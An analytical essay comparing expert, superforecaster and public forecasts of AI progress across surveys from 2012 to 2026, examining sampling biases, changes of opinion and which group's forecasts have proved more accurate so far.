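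Fors Connolly and colleagues describe this as expertise going with more conservative estimates for advanced AI, but age may explain part of it. Older Swedes rated their knowledge lower (a correlation of −0.31) and expected superintelligence sooner (−0.19). The standard formula for holding age constant gives

(0.144 − 0.314 × 0.190) / √[(1 − 0.314²) × (1 − 0.190²)] ≈ 0.09

About 320 people gave a date for superintelligence, and a correlation of 0.09 in a group that size is too weak to distinguish from chance.

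These correlations seem to leave out everyone who answered "never". Age had a correlation of −0.12 with the date for machines doing all jobs, which the paper doesn't mark as statistically significant, although a correlation of that size would be significant among all 938 people who answered. The Swedish data therefore show that self-rated knowledge had little relation to *when* people expect human-level AI, among those who expect it. They are weaker evidence on *whether* people expect it, the question that divided Swedes most.

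Knowledge of AI may matter more for whether people expect developments to happen than for when they expect them. Fors Connolly and colleagues sorted respondents into three groups by their answers to five other questions. People who rated their knowledge as good had 2.78 times the odds of being in the optimistic group rather than in a small sceptical group that expected little from AI, good or bad. The researchers had predicted the opposite, that knowledge would affect when people expected things to happen but not whether they expected them.

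Neither survey tested respondents' knowledge of AI, and people often misjudge how much they know. But if knowledge alone produced a gap of several decades, even these rough measures should have shown more of that gap.

### People who choose to answer

Experts differ from the public in other ways too. They chose their field, and then they chose to answer a survey about it.

The clearest example is Müller and Bostrom's poll of 2012 and 2013. Walsh suspected that it included too many AGI specialists, and AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives separate results for most of the groups. The last row shows Walsh's news readers for comparison.

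| Group | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of an AGI conference | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Everyone polled, including the most cited AI authors | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Readers of The Conversation (Walsh, 2017) | unknown | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

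By Walsh's count, 72 of the 170 replies came from the AGI conference group, which had a response rate of 64%. That implies the group received about 110 of the roughly 550 invitations. A fifth of the people invited therefore gave more than two-fifths of the answers, and the response rate among everyone else was about 22%.

Müller and Bostrom recognized that skeptics might not respond to their survey. Their invitation, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked people to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". But it also said the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*, which may have attracted people who already took the subject seriously and put off those who didn't.

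The AGI researchers' dates are within five years of the news readers' at every probability. The AGI researchers had presumably thought about human-level AI far more than the news readers had, and more than most of the mainstream researchers, whose median was 2061. So more thought does not reliably lead to later dates. Walsh's explanation is that AGI researchers are predisposed to expect early success. This is plausible, since few people would devote a career to something they didn't expect until 2150. If so, their beliefs led them to the field, and we can't assume their dates come from what they learned there.

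The same could be true of mainstream researchers in the other direction. Someone who thinks general intelligence is far off has a good reason to work on a narrower problem instead, such as getting software to read mammograms.

But the AGI group accounts for only part of the difference between the two expert surveys. Respondents from the philosophy conference and the Greek association gave 2048 and 2050, still more than ten years earlier than Walsh's AI experts did.

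Walsh also describes a survey that Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, ran in March 2016 because he had similar doubts about the poll. Etzioni asked 193 established researchers honoured as Fellows of the AAAI when we will achieve superintelligence, and 80 replied. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Superintelligence is a higher standard than HLMI, and Etzioni offered only four answers, so the results are hard to compare with the poll's. But they suggest that few eminent mainstream researchers expect a breakthrough soon.

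### Who joined LEAP

LEAP's lists contained about 4,000 experts, and 280 (7%) had completed at least one survey when Murphy and colleagues published the first results. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. Effective altruism is a movement concerned with how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. Employees of the top AI companies made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who responded.

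Murphy and colleagues then weighted the answers so that both groups had about the same influence as they would have had if everyone had replied. The results barely changed. This is better evidence than exists for the older surveys, but the weighting corrects only for the characteristics they measured, and can't correct for experts who declined because they thought the exercise was silly.

LEAP's public participants are unusual for a different reason, because most had taken part in earlier projects lasting several weeks. This could hide a gap between the public and the experts, since people who enjoy research and read the background material may end up reasoning much as the experts do. It could also create a gap, since someone who has learned from earlier forecasting studies to start from the current figure and adjust it a little will give low forecasts for anything that grows fast.

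Walsh's respondents had the opposite bias, if anything, since they found his survey through an article about machines overtaking people. Sampling enthusiastic members of the public in 2017 and careful ones in 2025 could produce opposite gaps with the experts, even if the average person's view had not changed.

### Forecasters without AI expertise

Superforecasters allow a better test because they qualified by forecasting geopolitics accurately, not by knowing about AI. Their forecasts should be closer to the public's if AI expertise explains the gap between experts and the public, and closer to the experts' if care and practice in forecasting matter more.

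On LEAP's 68 comparable forecasts, they appear to side with the experts:

| Compared with the experts | Public | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted less progress | 71% | 26% |
| No detectable difference | 9% | 69% |
| Predicted more progress | 21% | 4% |
| Median time spent on each survey | 29 minutes | 90 minutes |

Whether a difference is detectable depends heavily on how many people answered. Murphy and colleagues could detect quite small differences between the experts and the roughly 1,000 members of the public, but with fewer than 60 superforecasters, a difference had to be about twice as large to be detected.

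They also report a measure that doesn't have this problem. In a random pair of one expert and one member of the public, the expert is 16 percentage points more likely to predict the faster progress than the slower. When the expert is paired with a superforecaster, the margin is 9.8 points. Superforecasters therefore also tend to predict slower progress than experts do, but by this measure the gap is about 60% as large as the public's.

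The average also hides large differences in both directions. For driverless taxi rides in 2030, the typical superforecaster gave a range of 4% to 20%, compared with 5% to 20% for the public and 8% to 35% for the experts. The experts differed from the other two groups, which largely agreed, by taking a very fast rollout more seriously. But superforecasters gave the highest forecast for AI-discovered drugs, which they expected to bring in 45% of the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, compared with 25% for the experts and 15% for the public.

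Better forecasters among the public don't seem to expect faster or slower AI progress overall either. Murphy and colleagues split LEAP's public participants in half by their accuracy on 24 earlier questions, on subjects such as Meta's share price. The more accurate half predicted less progress than the other half in 28% of the 68 AI forecasts, more progress in 22%, and about the same in the rest. If good forecasting habits led people to the experts' view, the more accurate half should have predicted clearly more progress.

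Attention could still affect forecasts. Nearly everyone in LEAP's public group is more attentive than an ordinary survey respondent, so a comparison within that group can't show how people forecast when they hardly think about the question. Superforecasters spent twice as long on each survey as the experts did, and some may have learned a good deal about AI while answering.

### Experts who know different things

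Forecasts also rarely differed significantly between types of expert, even though an economist may know less than a computer scientist about how a language model works. When Murphy and colleagues compared LEAP's four types of expert, they found statistically significant differences in just 32 of 408 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 20.

The groups are small, so this test would miss many real differences. But a rough calculation suggests that if computer scientists differed from economists as much as experts in general differ from the public, at least a third of the comparisons should have shown a difference, and fewer than 8% did. The agreement between Walsh's AI and robotics experts also suggests that forecasts differ less between fields than between experts and the public.

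This makes it unlikely that detailed knowledge of how AI works moves forecasts, but general familiarity with the field still might. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for economists who had published on AI or attended conferences about it, so these economists probably read the same reports and hear the same arguments as the computer scientists. Economists who had never taken an interest in AI might answer much more like the public.

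### A finding that didn't hold up

For a few years, direct evidence seemed to show that expertise makes no difference. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They reported that expert predictions were "indistinguishable" from those of non-experts, and that both groups most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

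The comparison was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to how Armstrong and Sotala had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed. According to another copy of her post, AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the main clue was that their public dataset doesn't divide people into experts and non-experts.

People still cite the 2012 paper, but the error removes its evidence that the two groups agree, without providing any evidence that they disagree. Even if the finding had been correct, AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* would have treated it as only weak evidence that the experts lack relevant expertise.

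Published predictions are a doubtful basis for comparing experts with non-experts. A researcher who expects human-level AI in 200 years has little reason to announce it, and an editor has little reason to print it. If both groups publish mainly when they expect human-level AI soon, their published dates could look alike even if the groups as a whole disagreed by decades.

### Why knowledge might matter

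Walsh thinks that specialists give later dates because they see the technical obstacles. He didn't ask his experts for their reasons, so for human-level AI this remains conjecture. LEAP's question about drugs offers some support on a narrower subject:

| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that AI discovered | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 2040 | 25% | 15% |

Experts who gave low forecasts pointed out that a drug typically takes more than ten years to win approval, and that no AI-discovered drug appeared to have reached the final stage of trials. Somebody who knows this will expect almost nothing from AI-discovered drugs by 2027, whatever they think of AI. The approval time matters much less for 2040, and the experts were more confident than the public about that date.

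The 2018 and 2019 forecasts of HLMI have a partly similar shape, since the public and the researchers disagreed most about the next ten years. Walsh's survey doesn't fit as well, since his experts' dates were later than the news readers' by the widest margin at the 90% level.

Technical knowledge can also be a reason to expect faster progress. Some LEAP experts gave high forecasts for a mathematics benchmark because the top-scoring "reasoning" models were a new type of system and so likely to improve quickly. Others thought the quickest gains had already happened. Making either argument takes some knowledge of the field, which may be why experts disagree so much with one another.

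Another popular explanation for experts' caution is that they remember failed promises, such as Marvin Minsky's forecast of 1970. Some of LEAP's experts mention broken promises, and one complained that self-driving cars had always fallen short of Elon Musk's claims. But as a group they expected many more driverless taxi rides than the public did, so these memories can't have held them back much on that question. Whether such memories affected Walsh's experts is conjecture.

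The idea that news and science fiction make the public expect human-level AI early is conjecture too. It also fits poorly with LEAP, whose public respondents have seen far more news about AI than people had in 2017 but expect less progress than the experts do.

Heads of AI companies have predicted some of the earliest arrival dates. Murphy and colleagues quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything. Some experts cite such claims to support their forecasts. LEAP asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. Experts with high forecasts most often cited a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one. Most experts with low forecasts didn't mention the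 remark, and a few dismissed it.

This shows that experts use executives' claims in their arguments, but not that the claims changed anyone's mind, because an expert who was already confident would be more likely to quote Hassabis. The remark also did not create a gap between experts and the public, who gave similar forecasts on this question. Executives' influence on forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive is therefore still conjecture.

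The last possible explanation is personal experience with chatbots. It can't explain the gaps of 2017 and 2018, since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. It might have affected the later surveys, but it isn't clear in which direction. Someone who gets a chatbot's help with a contract may conclude that AI will replace lawyers, while someone who catches it inventing a court case may conclude that it won't. Use is also hard to measure. Murphy and colleagues cite polls in which fewer than half of Americans said they used AI products, although 99% used a product containing AI, such as a navigation app, every week. This explanation is also conjecture until someone compares the forecasts of heavy users and non-users.

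### Expecting benefits and expecting speed

The Americans surveyed expected HLMI sooner than the researchers surveyed in 2016 did, but rated its long-run impact lower. On a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good), the Americans averaged −0.17 and the researchers 0.08. Many writers call the group with the earlier dates "optimistic", as the Center for the Governance of AI does with the American public, but the label describes when that group expects HLMI, not whether they think it will be good.

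A larger comparison of attitudes comes from Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* (2025), which covers American adults and AI experts:

| Over the next 20 years | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the United States | 56% | 17% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 74% | 17% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% |
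| Fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Fewer jobs for lawyers | 38% | 23% |
| Fewer jobs for teachers | 31% | 43% |
| Fewer jobs for cashiers | 73% | 73% |

The first two rows contain no forecasts of what AI will be able to do, so they don't show that experts expect faster progress. Someone who welcomes AI may expect it to stay modest for decades, and someone who dreads it may expect powerful AI within five years.

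The rows about jobs are more relevant, and in them the group more likely to expect losses varies by occupation. Experts were nearly twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers, which matches their higher forecasts for driverless taxis in LEAP. But the public was much more likely to expect fewer jobs overall. An expert who expects trucks to drive themselves may also expect new kinds of work to appear, so the overall question is partly about economics.

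Pew Research Center asked whether AI will be able to think for itself within 20 years, which is the closest it came to asking for a date for human-level AI. The experts were more sceptical than the public: 40% of the public thought it would, while 48% of the experts called it unlikely. The same experts were far more hopeful than the public about AI's effect on the country, so their greater hope did not come with an expectation of faster progress.

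LEAP has a similar exception to its usual pattern. On average, the public expected 26% of the panel to describe progress by 2030 as "rapid", and the experts expected 23%. Perhaps the public predicts faster progress than experts when a question describes a humanlike or all-powerful machine, and slower progress when the answer is a specific figure, such as a share of taxi rides. That would help to reconcile the older surveys with LEAP, but it is conjecture, and one result counts against it. LEAP's public gave AI an average 22% chance of matching the printing press or the Industrial Revolution by 2040, while the experts gave it 32%.

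In the Swedish survey, education was the strongest predictor of belonging to the optimistic group, but it was almost unrelated to the date people gave for machines doing all jobs.

The experts' optimism may also partly reflect how many of them are men. In Pew's survey, 63% of the male experts expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of the female experts. That 27-point gap is more than two-thirds as large as the gap between experts and the public. More than three-quarters of LEAP's experts are men.

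## How expert and public dates moved between 2016 and 2026

The gap between experts and the public could also have reversed because people changed their minds, which they have had plenty of reason to do since 2017. Comparing two different surveys can't show that anyone did. Showing that requires repeating the same question, in the same words, with the same kind of people.

Very few questions meet this standard. ESPAI has one for researchers, about human-level AI. The closest equivalent for the public is an AIMS question about sentient AI. LEAP has repeated one question with both groups, about how much AI will matter by 2040.

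### Three rounds of ESPAI

The ESPAI teams used the same "every task" definition of HLMI in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and averaged the answers in the same way.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) deliberately repeated the first round, asking almost all of the same questions and surveying authors from the same two machine learning conferences. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues doesn't belong in this series because it changed the definition of HLMI.

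Between 2016 and 2022, the researchers' date moved by only one year, as we would expect if AI had advanced about as fast as they predicted. The date then moved 13 years in the fourteen months between the second and third rounds.

### The 13-year jump

The change in answers between 2022 and 2023 is unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues compared the two years' answers from researchers who got the fixed-probability form, using a test that excludes the most extreme answers, and found a p-value of 0.0001.

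The jump probably didn't come from surveying different people. The 2023 round drew on six publication venues instead of two, but 58% of its respondents had published at the two original conferences, and their opinions were very similar to those of the whole sample.

The question format can't explain the jump either. In 2023, the forecast wait was 34 years even with the fixed-year form alone, shorter than the 37 years for both forms combined in 2022.

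Some smaller differences are harder to rule out. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) mentions changes to the order and flow of the questions, and earlier questions can influence later answers. The share of respondents who finished the survey also rose, from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023. Neither change looks big enough to shorten a forecast by 13 years, but nobody has measured their effects.

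Most researchers don't reply to the survey, which could bias the forecast date in any round. The evidence for 2023 suggests that a higher response rate would have made the date earlier. In all three rounds, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI sooner than those with one from North America. In 2023, those with a first degree from Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as researchers in general, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

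The most plausible explanation is that researchers really did come to expect HLMI sooner. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds. Grace and colleagues also mention two widely publicised open letters about AI safety and the first serious government efforts to regulate AI. They didn't ask respondents whether these events had changed their minds, so we can't tell how much of the change came from using the new systems and how much from hearing others talk about them.

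The shift also looks larger at the 50% mark than elsewhere on the curve. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved only two years, from 2029 to 2027. But measured from the year of each survey, the wait for a 10% chance fell from seven years to four, and the wait for a 50% chance fell from 37 years to 24. Both waits shrank by more than a third, which takes more years off a distant date than off a near one.

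Forecasts for narrower tasks moved between 2022 and 2023, although the change in dates looks small. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 of the same tasks in both years, such as folding laundry and writing a good high school history essay. The dates became earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and on average they moved one year earlier. Because the surveys were fourteen months apart, the average wait shrank by more than two years, which is a large change for a task that was less than ten years away.

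The evidence over the longer period is more mixed. Of 18 tasks first included in 2016, researchers have since given a later date for 15 and an earlier date for only three. This may be partly because some of the original dates had passed. If researchers in 2016 expected a task to be feasible by 2021, and those surveyed in 2022 thought it still wasn't, the new date had to be later. The survey teams kept every task on the list whether or not they thought AI could already do it.

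That can't explain what happened to forecasts for the full automation of labour, which researchers always put many decades away. The date by which they gave it a 50% chance moved from the late 2130s in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022, then to 2116 in 2023. So between 2016 and 2022, researchers became slightly more confident about machines doing every task but less confident about machines doing every job. Someone who looked only at the question about jobs would conclude that expert opinion moved away from the public's early dates for six years and then towards them.

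### The December 2024 round

AI Impacts ran ESPAI a fourth time in December 2024 and published the results in 2026. According to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences took part. Todd, a writer and LEAP panel member, quotes the round's forecast for mathematics but not its date for human-level AI.

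If that date is close to 2047, researchers probably revised their views once, after ChatGPT, and then stopped. If it is much earlier, their views were still changing when LEAP began, six months after this round. The round can't show what researchers think now, because its respondents answered before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026.

### What Americans expected of sentient AI

AIMS began in 2021, and its main survey has included the question "how many years from now do you think that robots/AIs will be sentient?" Pauketat and colleagues report that in 2023 Americans expected sentient AI sooner than they had in 2021, with a median of five years. The public's expectations moved in the same direction as the researchers' over roughly the same period, during which ChatGPT was released.

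*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) describes the third wave, conducted in November and December 2024. In that wave, 35% of 1,099 US adults believed that sentient AI was possible, 25% believed it was not, and 40% were unsure, compared with 38%, 24% and 38% in 2023. With samples of this size, the fall from 38% to 35% could easily be chance.

Expectations about AI sentience are a poor substitute for expectations about AI ability. A person might expect machines to do every job without feeling anything, or think that a chatbot has feelings but could never run a business. The AIMS question about human-level AI would be much more useful, but the only result for it is from the 2023 supplement. The two questions about dates in the third wave were about sentience and about when AI welfare would become an important social issue.

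### Two samples of the same public

The third wave also shows how much the choice of respondents matters. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis gave the survey to their usual sample, recruited by the polling company Ipsos and other panels, and to 1,510 Americans recruited through the "Representative Sample" option on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Both groups answered in the same two months.

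| | Usual sample | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Sentient AI does not exist yet | 45% | 64% |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Supports a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |

The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. The 19-point difference in the second row is far larger than any change between 2023 and 2024 in the share of Americans who thought sentient AI was possible. Differences in age, income, politics and experience of AI explained little of the gap on most of the attitudes examined, so weighting the Prolific answers by these traits would not have made them match the other sample's.

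The Americans YouGov interviewed in 2018 may not be comparable with LEAP's public participants, whose research experience makes them more like Prolific users. If such people are less likely to believe that human-level AI is near, LEAP would have found a more sceptical public in 2018 than YouGov did. Nobody has tested this for human-level AI, but answers about sentient AI suggest the same pattern.

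### LEAP's repeated question

The Forecasting Research Institute asked in the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panelists spread their probabilities over Nate Silver's ten-level scale, on which credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 (century), agriculture at 9 (millennium) and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute then calculated the average level each group expected:

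| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

If we take the names of the levels literally, each level is ten times rarer than the one below. By that measure, the experts went from expecting a technology of the kind that comes along every 72 years to one that comes along every 115 years. The superforecasters went from 32 years to 78, and the public only from 15 to 18.

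The expert and superforecaster figures come from 264 people who answered both times, so the rise can't be due to different people taking part. ESPAI surveys a new sample in each round, so changes between its rounds could be due to who took part.

But most individual forecasts didn't change much. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% raised theirs by more than a level and 11% lowered theirs by more than a level. The average increase is the net result of these moves in both directions. Expert opinion also became more concentrated, as the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%.

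In LEAP, the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81 levels, and the gap between superforecasters and the public doubled from 0.32 to 0.64. The gaps are widening because experts and superforecasters are raising their forecasts while the public mostly isn't, not because the public has become more sceptical.

Most of the gap already existed in the first wave, though, so events in those nine months can't have caused it. The question also measures expected impact rather than arrival, so an expert might have raised their forecast without changing their date for human-level AI.

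### A comparison from October 2026

A newer survey also found that people who work on AI expect faster progress than the public does. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and the staff of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the same questions. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

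The question about a Nobel-level discovery allows a fairer comparison than the one about respondents' own jobs. Most work at an AI company happens on a computer, so an Anthropic programmer and a roofer could agree completely about AI and still answer the job question very differently.

Anthropic's employees are also an extreme group of experts. They chose to work at a company that expects powerful AI soon, and many of them have a financial interest in its success, so the 52-point gap probably overstates how far the public's views are from those of AI researchers in general. The survey has no earlier round, so it can't show whether either group has changed its mind.

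### Whether changing opinions could have reversed the gap

No one has surveyed both experts and the public with the same question about human-level AI in 2017 or 2018 and again in recent years. We therefore partly have to infer whether the gap between their answers has reversed, but we can work out how far opinions would have had to move for that to happen.

In 2018, the American public's 50% date for human-level AI was 2026 and the researchers' was 2061. By 2023, the researchers' date had moved to 2047. If the public's date had not changed, the gap would have shrunk from 35 years to 21, with the public's date still earlier. The order would have reversed only if the public's date had moved more than two decades later, or if the researchers' date had moved much earlier after 2023.

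The public's date must have moved somewhat, because 2026 is here. Someone who always feels that human-level AI is about eight years away would have said 2026 when asked in 2018 and would say 2034 now, without any change in attitude. That is still 13 years earlier than 2047.

Nothing in the other surveys suggests that the public's date moved by twenty years or more. Americans came to expect sentient AI sooner between 2021 and 2023, and in the Future of Life Institute's poll of autumn 2025, about half expected expert-level AI within two years. Those questions were worded differently from the 2018 one, so they can't substitute for asking it again. Still, if Americans had come to expect much later dates, two polls with such different wording would probably have shown it.

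LEAP gives little sign that the researchers' date has fallen far since 2023. In spring 2026, its experts' median year for AGI was 2050, even assuming that AGI arrives this century. LEAP's definition and mix of professions differ from ESPAI's, so the 2050 date doesn't show that experts have become more cautious since 2023 either.

Changing opinions therefore explain part of the difference between the older surveys and LEAP, mostly because experts moved towards the public's earlier dates. The rest probably comes from LEAP's different questions, about things such as taxi rides and working hours, and its more practised respondents. If so, the public may still expect human-level AI sooner than experts do, while expecting less from AI by 2030.

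## Which group has been nearer the truth so far

On the LEAP forecasts that can already be checked, the experts have been as accurate as the public or more so, and both groups underestimated AI progress. Forecasts of human-level AI are harder to score because most of the dates are still in the future and its arrival is a single event.

### LEAP forecasts that events have overtaken

We can compare the forecasts for four of LEAP's questions about AI's abilities with what has happened since. Two were about FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that take specialists hours or days, and LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The other two were about METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks and the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem.

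| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | close to experts | 27% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | close to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | 14% | below 23% | below 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
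| Chance of a Millennium Prize solution by the end of 2027 | 10% | close to experts | close to experts | Riemann hypothesis proved in November 2026 |

The forecasts are medians from LEAP's reports, except for the two "below 23%" entries. Those come from Todd, who forecast 23% and describes this as well above the average in all three groups.

The public underestimated FrontierMath scores by more than the experts did for both dates. For the end of 2025, the median expert's forecast was about 10 percentage points too low, and the public's median forecast was about 14 points too low. For the end of 2027, the experts' forecast is already at least 39 points too low and the public's at least 56. These gaps cannot shrink, because the question asks for the highest score reached by then.

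Panelists also gave a high estimate, which they thought AI had a one-in-four chance of beating. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert's high estimate for the end of 2030 was 93%, and the public's was 65%. AI passed both figures more than four years before that date.

A change to the test complicates the comparison. Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, released a new version in June 2026, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the three tiers LEAP had asked about and removed another five. If every error had made a right answer count as wrong, a perfect solver would have scored only 57% on the old version. The experts' 55% for 2027 would then look about right, and the public's 38% would still be too low. Probably not every error had that effect, but part of the rise from 40.7% to 94% may come from better marking.

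The programming forecasts went out of date within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert, surveyed between 20 November and 20 December 2025, expected a score of 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, and Todd puts the best score at the end of that year at 53%.

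These percentages describe very few problems. According to a reader's comment under the post, the hard set had 15 problems at the time. The leading models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' 14% for 2026 therefore meant about two solved problems.

The time-horizon forecasts were closer to one another and, at first, to the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May 2026, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year, but not yet the experts' or the superforecasters'.

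In October, Todd thought his forecast of six hours by the end of 2026 was on track. If he is right, all three groups' forecasts were two and a half to three hours too low, an error much larger than the half-hour difference between them. AI would also be less than half a doubling away from eight-hour tasks, so the superforecasters, who gave the earliest date for those, might be the closest.

### The mathematics that almost nobody expected

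The Millennium Prize question doesn't show which group was nearer the truth. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027 and 20% by 2030, and the public and the superforecasters gave similar answers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). Todd reports that AI also seems to have solved another, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

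Some forecasts were low because of the prize rules. At least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and the award, and many panelists with low forecasts thought this made the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible to meet, whatever AI could do. A panelist could therefore have expected the proof and still answered 10%. Others doubted AI's abilities. One specialist quoted by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that current AI could not do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all".

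In ESPAI's December 2024 round, conference researchers' median estimate was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054, according to Todd. AI solved one less than two years later. LEAP's experts gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040, so their forecast would have reached 50% in about 2037 or 2038.

LEAP's question was easier because substantial help from AI was enough to count. Its experts also answered after AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, while the ESPAI researchers answered before then. ESPAI doesn't survey the public, so we can't tell whether ordinary people would have missed by more or less than 28 years.

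### How much a few good forecasts are worth

AI did better than the groups' central forecasts on nearly all of these questions, so whichever group expected more progress was bound to be more accurate. The four LEAP questions are also closer to one test than to four. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath tend to rise with scores on programming and computer-use tests, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying ability. Panelists who expected the recent pace to continue did better than those who expected it to slow down.

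Todd scored a wider set of forecasts in October 2026, covering 18 months of progress. He judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen within six months usually took six to 18 months.

His examples include revenue and use at work as well as benchmarks. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

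Todd is a LEAP panelist, so he is judging his own forecasts as well as other people's. He is frank about his mistakes, which include giving a 7% chance of a Millennium Prize solution by December 2027. But he chose which forecasts to discuss, and most are about software, mathematics and revenue, where AI has moved quickly. He mentions only briefly that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

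His low ranking of the public agrees with LEAP's figures, but his ranking of superforecasters fits them less well. The superforecasters' forecasts were close to the experts' on FrontierMath, and they expected a slightly longer time horizon than the experts did.

Todd admits to an error that may explain some of the public's low forecasts. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Anyone who adds a fixed number of points each year will underestimate progress that compounds. The public's median forecasts for FrontierMath were 27%, 38% and 50% for the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, a steady rise of four to six points a year.

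### An earlier contest between experts and superforecasters

The better evidence for Todd's view of superforecasters comes from a tournament in 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields forecast risks to humanity and related technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Four were about AI, and the table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

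| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each outcome at least twice the probability that superforecasters did. But they were also more optimistic about green technology, where their forecasts were less accurate. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. The experts were also further off than the superforecasters in predicting how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

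Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts may therefore have been more accurate on AI partly because they tend to expect a lot from technology in general, and those expectations happened to be right for AI in these years.

A sample of educated members of the public did far worse than the tournament's experts and superforecasters, with accuracy about what we would expect from a participant at the third percentile. That result covers energy and weapons as well as AI, so we can't tell from it how well the public forecast AI in particular. Individually, the experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than a formula that simply extended the current trend.

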